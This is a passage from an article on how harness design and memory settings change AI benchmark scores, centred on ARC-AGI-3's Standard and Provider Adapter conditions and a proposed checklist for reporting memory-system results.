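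Reynolds also predicts that systems with poor retention will get worse at new reasoning problems after 72 hours. That looks wrong for frozen models, because their weights don't change in that time. By Reynolds's own criteria, finding no decline would count against the theory behind the tests, but the retests would still be a good way to measure memory.

### How ARC Prize scores one model twice

The same boundary dispute arose over ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. It doesn't test memory between sessions, but a player has to remember what it learns during a game. When the test came out in March 2026, ARC Prize excluded custom harnesses from its official scores. According to The Decoder, this was because the test should measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built software for the task. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made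 harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness held models back by discarding their private reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so it can continue. Both settings are standard in ChatGPT and Codex.

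Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further with Schema, the harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. These are GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the same public games, with the same weights.

| Software around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
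| Reasoning kept, long conversations compacted | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

The Schema score has an extra advantage because Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games that scored below 80, then kept the better result. Anyone can also develop a harness on the public games. Still, these advantages are unlikely to explain most of the 82-point gap.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its complaint is sound for anyone deciding whether to use Codex. A test with memory off can badly understate how well a product performs when people use it with memory on. The higher score would, however, mislead a developer whose own software discards the reasoning.

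In September 2026, ARC Prize responded by adopting two official conditions and labelling every score with its condition. In the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the context-management features the model's maker designed for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats Standard scores as a comparison between models and adapter scores as a measure of how well a model does with its maker's features. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, and the adapter run cost about a third less.

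Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the scores as of early December.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude leads in the only condition with scores for all three models, but ranking them by their highest published scores puts Astra first and Claude last. Astra leads Gemini by 20.5 points with the Standard harness but by only 2.5 with the adapter, where neither has much room to improve.

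Labels don't prevent people from comparing scores from different harnesses. When Astra came out, many reports compared its best score with the adapter, 99.9%, with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the same private games with the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own launch coverage did this. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

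ARC Prize has other rules that would suit memory tests. It leaves tools such as web search and code execution off by default and declares any exception. It publishes costs, calculated at retail prices, and replays that show every move. Custom harnesses go on a separate community leaderboard, which is limited to general-purpose, reproducible systems. Most scores there are unverified. The published Astra runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791, which seems to break the testing policy's cap of $10,000 per run.

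### What to report with a memory score

Published memory research rarely gives enough detail for comparisons like these. Huang and colleagues surveyed 52 memory systems from 2023 to 2026 and found that all of them had accuracy figures, but only 21% had any measure of efficiency. Half had been tested on just one benchmark and had no efficiency figures.

Six items would let readers judge what a score covers. The example is Qwen3-32B's 0.452 on LoCoMo with linked notes.

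| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Which parts of the system get credit | Harness: the model and a store that the researchers attached |
| Store | What it holds and how information gets back to the model | Linked notes on messages, which software searches for each question |
| Writer | Who or what decides what goes in | GPT-4o-mini, not the model that answers |
| History length | Tokens and sessions between learning and recall | About 16,000 tokens per conversation, over at most 32 sessions |
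| Cost | Time or money, including the cost of building the store | 8.7 seconds per question, including writing the notes |
| Baseline | The same model's score with the store empty | No published number |

For a product such as ChatGPT, the report should also give the date and the subscription plan. It should include one score with memory on, for people deciding whether to use the product, and one with memory off, for people comparing the underlying models.
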